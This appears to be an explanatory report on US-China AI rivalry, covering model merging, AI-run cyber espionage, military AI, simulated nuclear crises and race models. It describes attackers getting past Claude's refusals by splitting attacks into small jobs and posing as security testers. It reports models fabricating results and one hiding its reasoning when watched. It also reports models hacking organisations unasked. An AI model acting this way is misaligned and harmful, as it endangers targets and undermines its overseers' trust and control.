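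### Why engineers cannot average two unrelated models

Engineers can combine two versions of the same base model by averaging their corresponding weights. This often works well because further training usually changes the weights only slightly, so the two versions stay similar and a model with weights between theirs also performs well. If one version was trained further on law and the other on medicine, the average may be fairly good at both.

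Averaging fails for separately trained models, even if they have the same design and do the same thing. A tiny network with two units shows why. Each unit multiplies the input *x* by a number, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and then multiplies by a second number. The network adds the two units' outputs.

In model A, both numbers are 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second. For an input of 5, the first unit gives 5 and the second gives 0. For −5, the first gives 0 and the second gives −5. Model A therefore always returns its input. Model B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it also returns its input. Averaging the two models pairs each 1 with a −1, so every number in the averaged model is 0 and it always returns 0.

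Separately trained language models have this problem in every layer, because each layer has thousands of units whose order differs between models. Researchers have found ways to match the units of some small networks with identical designs before averaging their weights. An American and a Chinese frontier model would generally differ in number of layers, layer width and token vocabulary, which would leave many weights in one without a counterpart in the other.

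To make one model out of both, engineers would have to train a student on the two as teachers. They could minimise a weighted sum of the two losses, with weight *w* on the American teacher and 1 − *w* on the Chinese one. For each next token, a student that learned perfectly would end up with the probability

*s*(*v*) = *w* *a*(*v*) + (1 − *w*) *c*(*v*),

where *a* and *c* are the probabilities given by the American and Chinese models. Suppose the American model nearly always answers a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings and the Chinese model nearly always refuses. With equal weights the student would answer about half the time and refuse the other half, which is hardly a compromise between the two policies. Someone would have to decide what the joint model should do and train it accordingly.

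The alternative is to leave both models unchanged and run them side by side, with software that sends each request to one of them or lets them check each other's work. The Korea Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their own users' requests to Claude. If the accusation is true, some of their customers were already using an American and a Chinese model through a single service. Anthropic could end this by blocking the accounts that send the requests, but the Chinese companies would still have their own models.

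## AI in cyber operations and war, real and simulated

Since 2025, hackers whom investigators link to the Chinese state have used AI agents to break into foreign companies and ministries. American forces used an AI system to find targets in the 2026 war on Iran. People chose the enemy in all of these operations, and no national AI system is publicly known to have attacked another on its own initiative. When researchers put AI models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers, the models escalated readily.

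### Espionage with an American model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a handful. Its targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

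The operators had written software that split each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to separate copies of Claude. One copy might scan a network while another tried stolen passwords, and each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences, which was enough to get round its training to refuse such work.

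Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to steal. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the plan before approving it.

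Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle has probably shrunk since, judging by how often the best American models completed the simulated network attack in the British and American institutes' July 2026 test.

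Attribution is the weakest part of Anthropic's report. The company could see the accounts, the requests and the targets, but it published no evidence that the Chinese state was behind the intrusions. The choice of targets fits espionage, but Anthropic also campaigns for tighter restrictions on China, which could bias its attribution. An outsider can reasonably accept that the intrusions happened and remain unsure who ordered them.

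Anthropic says a Chinese state group used an American AI to attack foreign governments. The company stopped the attacks by banning the group's accounts, which took about ten days.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

No company can cut off hackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers. By autumn 2026 many attackers were using Chinese models, most often through ARTEX, a free program that turns a language model into a hacking agent. ARTEX gives the model a command line, a shared record of what it has found, and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. Its developer, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate.

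The FBI found DeepSeek's Flash models on most of the attacker-controlled ARTEX installations it examined, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The bureau said attackers use these models because the models are capable, cost little and raise no visible objection if the user describes the work as security testing.

The largest known campaign began on 17 October. The American security company CrowdStrike attributed it to a group it calls Vapor Panda, which it considers linked to China. In 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike estimated that about 140 of the attacks succeeded, including intrusions in which it has only moderate confidence (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike*, 2026). The company confirmed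 that at nine organisations the hackers went on to act inside the network, for example by installing a backdoor.

CrowdStrike saw more than 1,500 commands an hour with ARTEX, compared with the 40 at most that a skilled hacker used to send. A person still directed the work, and investigators recovered the operator's instructions in Chinese, including one to look for Windows machines that lacked CrowdStrike's security software. The operator also supplied material that the AI could not have found by itself. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the agents attacking a Greek government body began with a 2022 copy of its mail server's directory, which contained keys that nobody seemed to have changed since.

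Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has also seen a marked rise in such attacks since September. It found that the attackers got in through weak passwords and exposed systems that had gone unnoticed for years, not through new kinds of flaws, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. AI let them find these weaknesses in minutes. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. These counts include only attacks that CrowdStrike could see, and the increase may partly be due to the company looking harder.

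In early December the New York Times reported intrusions into an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database of warrants and background checks, and systems at the Agriculture Department. The Hindustan Times article *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that officials increasingly suspect hackers affiliated with China used ARTEX to carry them out. American agencies have not publicly confirmed this, and China rejects it, according to the article.

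Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a military confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems in this way. Both sides could then expect to win.

### Telling states from criminals

Attackers with quite different purposes use the same program and models. From late September to early October, someone used ARTEX and DeepSeek to steal customer data from South Korean banks, then asked an AI assistant for help finding Telegram groups that trade such data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike considered the attacker a Chinese speaker who wanted money. The FBI put the number of victims at about 67,000. No public evidence connects the thefts to the Chinese government.

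Amazon's decoy computers recorded another profitable scheme, in which attackers stole the digital keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then used them to run ARTEX agents that looked for more keys. Conquest by an AI would also involve taking over other people's computing resources to keep itself going, but this operation was small and run by humans. Amazon had moderate confidence that various groups linked to China were responsible for the activity it recorded, but it did not say they worked for the state.

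Investigators have better grounds for treating Vapor Panda as a spy group. Foreign ministries' mail is worth more to a government than to a thief, and CrowdStrike has followed the group since 2021. But the security companies' usual phrase, "China-nexus", covers anyone from an intelligence officer to a contractor who sells to one. Language is even weaker evidence of government ties. When the Russian security company Kaspersky described a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, it reported that the scripts contained Chinese comments and the operators kept business hours, but concluded only that they spoke Chinese.

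Experts also disagree about how skilled these attackers are. A CrowdStrike executive called Vapor Panda's campaign the first in which a state's hackers used AI agents on such a scale. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Rohit Nambiar, an analyst at Google, dismissed it as a warning shot from "skids", slang for amateurs who run other people's tools. He also said there was no evidence yet of hacking without a human involved.

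In its annual review, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted repeated AI-powered attacks on the country's infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*.

### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Much encryption depends on a calculation that is easy to do but impractically slow to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product could take longer than the age of the universe. A weakness is a shortcut that lets an eavesdropper reverse the calculation faster.

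OpenAI and Anthropic found the encryption weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before telling the public. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the dates of the discoveries, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*. They said the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

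Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch. It called the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", but said in a joint statement with two other government bodies that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported. Both statements can be true if the attacks are still too expensive or too limited for most uses. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's cyber agency, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

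The NSA had also asked the companies to pause this research or leave it to small teams that work closely with the agency. The companies appear to have continued. In their statement, they wrote, "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries" (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026).

Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack worked against any system in use, so publishing them gave criminals and spies nothing they could exploit. The December discoveries, however, concern systems people rely on every day.

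A secret of this kind could give a government an advantage over its rivals. Intelligence agencies already store encrypted messages they cannot read, hoping to decrypt them later. If the US government has learned a practical method from the companies, it may be able to read foreign messages that the senders think are safe. There is no public evidence that it has tried, and its visible response has been to tell people to upgrade.

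Any such advantage would probably be brief. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that other developers with equally strong models could too, and those developers now know from the announcement that there is something to look for. Given how far Chinese models lag, a Chinese company might make similar discoveries in 2027. It is unknown whether one already has, because it would presumably also tell its government first.

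### Maven in the war on Iran

The American military's best-known AI system is Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to label objects in drone video. The current version, built by Palantir, puts satellite images, drone feeds and other intelligence on one map, suggests targets and helps officers match them with weapons. Emelia Probasco reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

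The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That average of one every 86 seconds suggests that senior officers would find it hard to review every target, though it doesn't show how long anyone spent on each one, because many teams work at the same time.

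One strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children. American officials quoted in the press have blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

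Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. If he still does not know, Anthropic cannot learn from the case, whether or not Claude made a mistake.

The war shows that a government will use a commercial language model in combat while arguing with the company about the terms. Iran has no frontier model, so the war was not a contest between AI systems.

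### What the Chinese military is buying

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so nobody has comparable evidence of how its forces would use AI. The best public sources are the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) requests for bids and contract award notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes won many of them, but many young private firms and civilian universities also won contracts.

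In October 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of procurement records, patents and research papers and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The army wanted AI-powered robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had already shown a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions at up to 50 kilometres an hour.

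Some of this work depends on American technology. In 2024 Chinese researchers, including some from the PLA's main research academy, described a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's open-weight Llama model. Chinese military patents and tenders also mention Nvidia chips.

Tenders and contract awards show what an army wants and what it has agreed to buy, but not whether the product works or whether any unit uses it. The PLA also keeps its most sensitive purchases out of the public record. The Chinese records therefore support only the modest conclusion that the PLA is trying to use AI for much the same jobs as the American military, including reconnaissance, targeting and planning. They contain no sign of a system with authority to start a fight.

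### Simulated nuclear crises

AI could make a crisis between nuclear powers more dangerous even if leaders keep the final decision. Rendall and colleagues argue that faster, more automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and that a weaker state might let a machine decide whether to launch. They cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system as a precedent. Researchers study such crises through simulations in which language models play the leaders.

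In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and five co-authors had several models, including GPT-4, run imaginary countries. The models, now long out of date, tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

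On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions. Payne had scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores. A random accident sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

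At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones for the battlefield) in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack in 76%. The table shows each model's win rate against the other two and how often it reached each level in the 14 sides it played, counting both sides when it faced itself.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out threat | Reached all-out war |
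|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 29% | 7% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme nuclear options, and the accident rule raised them to the top of the scale.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model picked any of them in about 650 choices. The mildest action chosen was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. The other side reduced its own escalation after only a quarter of 268 moves at the nuclear level.

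GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games. In games without a deadline, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore its threats, and it lost every one. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened an all-out nuclear attack and won.

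### What a role-played crisis can show

Payne's scoring rules explain part of the escalation. Suppose that the two sides choose actions with scores *a* and *b*. The territory that the first side gains on that turn is roughly

*k*(*a* − *b*),

where *k* is a positive constant, and a side wins outright once it is five points of territory ahead. (Payne adjusts this for some nuclear moves, and fighting also wears down both sides' forces.) A side that concedes while its opponent holds firm therefore always loses ground. In a real crisis both sides can gain from a compromise. Kennedy and Khrushchev each agreed to withdraw missiles in 1962, and both did far better than they would have in a nuclear war. The game gives no points for that.

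The models were also playing assigned roles. Payne described one leader as a dramatic gambler and the other as anxious not to look weak, and in some scenarios the models read that the opportunity might not come again. A model that plays a reckless leader convincingly will make reckless choices. It may also treat the exercise as fiction, in which case its choices are weak evidence of what it would do with real weapons. The exercise had no human players for comparison. According to Payne, a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive.

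But the rules and roles cannot explain everything, because different models behaved differently when given the same rules and roles. In a scenario about a threatened alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of all-out nuclear attack. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. The difference must come largely from the models themselves, although some of it could be luck, since each pairing played the scenario only once.

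The most useful result is probably the effect of deadlines. A tester who had watched GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have called it safe, perhaps too timid. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the scenarios' other features, and newer models have since replaced the three models he tested. Still, any military that tests an AI adviser only in calm conditions could also wrongly conclude that it is safe.

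The games provide much less evidence about whether rival AIs would fight if nobody told them to, because Payne assigned the conflict and the sides. When two copies of Claude played rival leaders, they fought each other and were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, so being the same model did not make them cooperate in those roles. Tests in which models are free to cooperate are more directly relevant to whether rival AIs would merge.

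### Whether national AI systems have fought each other

No public case shows this. People chose the targets in the GTG-1002 and Vapor Panda campaigns and remained responsible for approving strikes in Iran. The attackers' AI agents made many decisions by themselves, but only about how to reach a goal someone had given them.

AI has already worked on both sides of a single attack. When Anthropic investigated GTG-1002, its staff used Claude to analyse the huge amount of data that the intruders' copies of Claude had generated. The copies on each side worked for whoever instructed them. As defenders automate more of their work, attacking and defending agents will probably respond to each other faster than people can follow, but the contest will still be between their owners.

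In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. This is the closest case to an AI attack that nobody ordered. OpenAI had not intended the hack and admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The incident shows that AI agents can break into another organisation without being asked. But Hugging Face is a private American company, and there is no evidence that the models were trying to weaken a rival AI or serve a country.

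Governments keep most cyber operations secret, so the public record could be missing many of them. Any missing attacks are more likely to be ones that officials ordered than ones that AI systems began by themselves, because states have been ordering such attacks for decades.

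## How a race lowers safety: the models and the record

While an AI developer spends time on safety, a rival can catch up. Theorists have modelled this pressure since at least 2013. In most of their models, developers take bigger risks when the race is close and when they badly want to stop a rival from winning. Theorists disagree about whether two countries that understood the danger would still race. In September 2026 the heads of several leading American laboratories backed a slowdown, and President Trump refused because he did not want to lose the lead over China.

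### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

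Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival winning. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by dropping its own safety below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under *s* − *D*, which is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

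*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety that doesn't provoke the second team into overtaking:

*s* = *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the race ends in disaster three times out of four. To overtake, the second team would have to abandon all precautions, which would make disaster certain. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. The second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.25 to overtake, and it would gain nothing, because it values a rival's safe AI at 0.5, and the leader's 50% chance of building one is also worth 0.25 to it. Halving the enmity raises the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead would.

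These results depend on the assumptions that there is a single prize and that every precaution slows the developer down. If customers pay for reliable models, or if second place is nearly as good as first, a developer has less reason to skip precautions.

### When knowing more raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams are safest when they know nobody's capabilities, including their own. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions. In that case, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

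A small cut in safety wins the race only if the rival is barely ahead. A team that doesn't know its rival's progress thinks this is unlikely, and the cut adds risk in every case where the team would have won anyway. When two teams know they are nearly level, each can see that a small cut would decide the race, so both keep cutting.

Knowing rivals' capabilities sometimes lowers the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capabilities and 67% if they know everyone's. More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. In the earlier example, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60% when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own.

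The contest between American and Chinese developers is close to the case of full information, since testers rank every new model within days, although developers can hide models they haven't released. But secrecy also makes trust harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Other theorists have found that information can help. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a 2024 model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager as showing that changes in what racers know can promote cooperation, and an earlier paper by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager for a similar effect from changing the cost of compute.

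### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, modelled two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B* for adopting the technology later. The countries tend to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they see in haste. If the risks exceed the advantage, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to hold back becomes more stable.

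Two of the model's assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that somebody always builds AGI, so the countries can agree to go slowly but not to forgo it. The other is that coming second has a positive payoff, whereas advocates of racing usually fear that the loser would be at the winner's mercy. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, RAND, 2026) later added risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and found that they could create conditions for cooperation.

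Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use the first column of figures below to represent the usual case for racing, which they reject. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states actually face a trust dilemma, in which each state likes mutual restraint best, so the second column swaps the top two values. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

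| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 2 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing no matter what its rival does, so both race and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. In the trust dilemma, with these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that its rival will too.

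Katzke and Futerman reach this ordering by accepting the assumptions of those who want to race, including that a superintelligence could defeat any army, even a nuclear power's. A state that seemed about to build one would then invite attack. If it lost control of the system, it would face the force it had planned to use on its enemies. If it kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's courts and legislature. Winning alone is therefore worth less than it seems, and two rational governments would each prefer that both stop.

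The argument depends on governments seeing these dangers. A president who thinks loss of control is science fiction will see a prisoner's dilemma. States would also need to check on each other, and Katzke and Futerman expect this to be feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks doubtful in 2026, because companies develop their most advanced systems in the same kind of data centres that serve ordinary customers. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to restraint, in this case a moratorium on superintelligence.

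### What competing developers have done

OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026). The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model behave the same way, each cutting its safety in response to the others. In 2026 OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and 80,000 Hours reports that the company released it anyway.

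OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed in 2026 that their models had hacked other organisations. In September, Google reported break-ins at three companies, four months after they happened and only after a newspaper asked, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These incidents are consistent with the prediction that competitors neglect precautions. But Meta attributed its own case to a badly set up test, a mistake that a laboratory with no rivals could also make.

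In July, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a letter, reproduced in the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop methods for pacing automated AI research, in case these methods are needed.

Competition can also spread good safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says those companies then became more interested in the same practices. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI quickly followed. Amodei admits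 that using competition to spread safety practices works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's approach pushes others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety.

### Slowing down by no more than the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had been improving much faster since the summer, as it helped to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face without being asked. Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He proposed slowing training rather than stopping it. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, companies in democracies would agree on limits, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with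 authoritarian ones.

According to Amodei, if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese developers who have not slowed down will overtake them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is the case where enmity is 1. The second team is willing to drop every precaution, so the leader can slow down for safety by no more than its lead. The United States could slow down more if the Chinese government minded an American victory less or feared a disaster more.

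Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but the American lead is probably only six to nine months, so he would like to lengthen it with chip controls and measures against distillation. Fist, Khan and colleagues also recommend extending the lead to allow more time for managing risks in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, though they are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

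A slowdown might also shrink the American lead by less than Amodei's rule implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. They learn from American models' answers, from published techniques, and from training materials that get cheaper after a few months. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the Americans so closely.

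The longer figure comes largely from compute. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, which in the past would have meant a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation halves that lead. If American companies delayed the release of each new model by six months, Chinese developers would wait six more months to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects that if American companies instead gave up compute or stopped using AI in research, they would lose part of their lead but probably not all.

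There is little evidence for the estimate of what distillation contributes, apart from sources such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1, so the exact number of months is very uncertain. The direction of the effect is more believable, because a follower who copies the leader depends partly on the leader's pace. However, holding back releases would not slow the development of dangerous abilities inside the companies.

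### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated what these steps would achieve, using a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers would keep working during the delay, so the company would lose little progress.

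The waiting period matters more, because it applies to every new model. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait for as long as AI was speeding up AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

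If these figures are roughly right, American companies could adopt the 60-day wait and probably stay ahead of China even if Chinese developers did not slow down. But they would gain about four months, far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay, since the company is the only source for the old date and the new one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share filing, as a risk to investors. The blogger believes Anthropic did move the date, because a false statement in such a filing could bring legal trouble. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, the trade-off that Armstrong and colleagues modeled.

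### Trump's refusal and the Chinese reaction

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they supported Amodei's September proposal. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Trump opposed it because the United States was ahead of China and had to stay ahead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump.

Trump has accepted some cooperation. The White House agreed in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. But a hotline does not slow either country's AI development.

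The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, joined the foreign ministry in dismissing the proposal as a way to hold China back. Amodei asks China to join a slowdown while asking Washington to keep China as far behind as possible. The second request makes the slowdown harder for China to accept, because agreeing to it on those terms would mean agreeing to stay behind.

Anthropic proposed the slowdown and would also benefit from it, because the leader keeps its place if every company slows down equally. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unregulated race is likely to end badly but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic is winning. This conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic set the limits, but it does not show that limits are unnecessary.

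### How large a lead would be enough

Zilan Qian, replying to Amodei, doubts that Americans will ever think their lead is large enough to slow down. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people recommend tighter chip controls so that the country could later slow down, and asked them how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded that the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better".

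Qian blames this on anxiety about losing, based on Chinese advantages that matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot replace the chips it lacks. Some prominent AI researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still working at one in 2025. An anxious official can therefore find a reason to keep racing even when Chinese models do badly on benchmarks.

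A few conversations in Washington cannot show how officials would act with a longer lead, but Qian has identified a real gap in the policy, since nobody in government has said how long a lead would be enough. Amodei's essay implies a minimum of a year or two. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any plausible lead. One way to lengthen the lead is to have AI speed up American research, which Amodei wants to slow down.

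### The case for racing, and an answer

Leopold Aschenbrenner put the case for racing most forcefully in 2024, when he wrote that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind this position. The first is that AGI is feasible soon, and the second is that whoever alone controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The third is that it matters enormously which country that is, since an authoritarian state could use its power to end free elections everywhere. The fourth is that some other country is already racing or soon will be.

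Supporters of racing add that faster progress would bring cures and economic growth sooner. They also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing down would delay safety research too. Amodei agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but he thinks today's models could give them enough to study for years.

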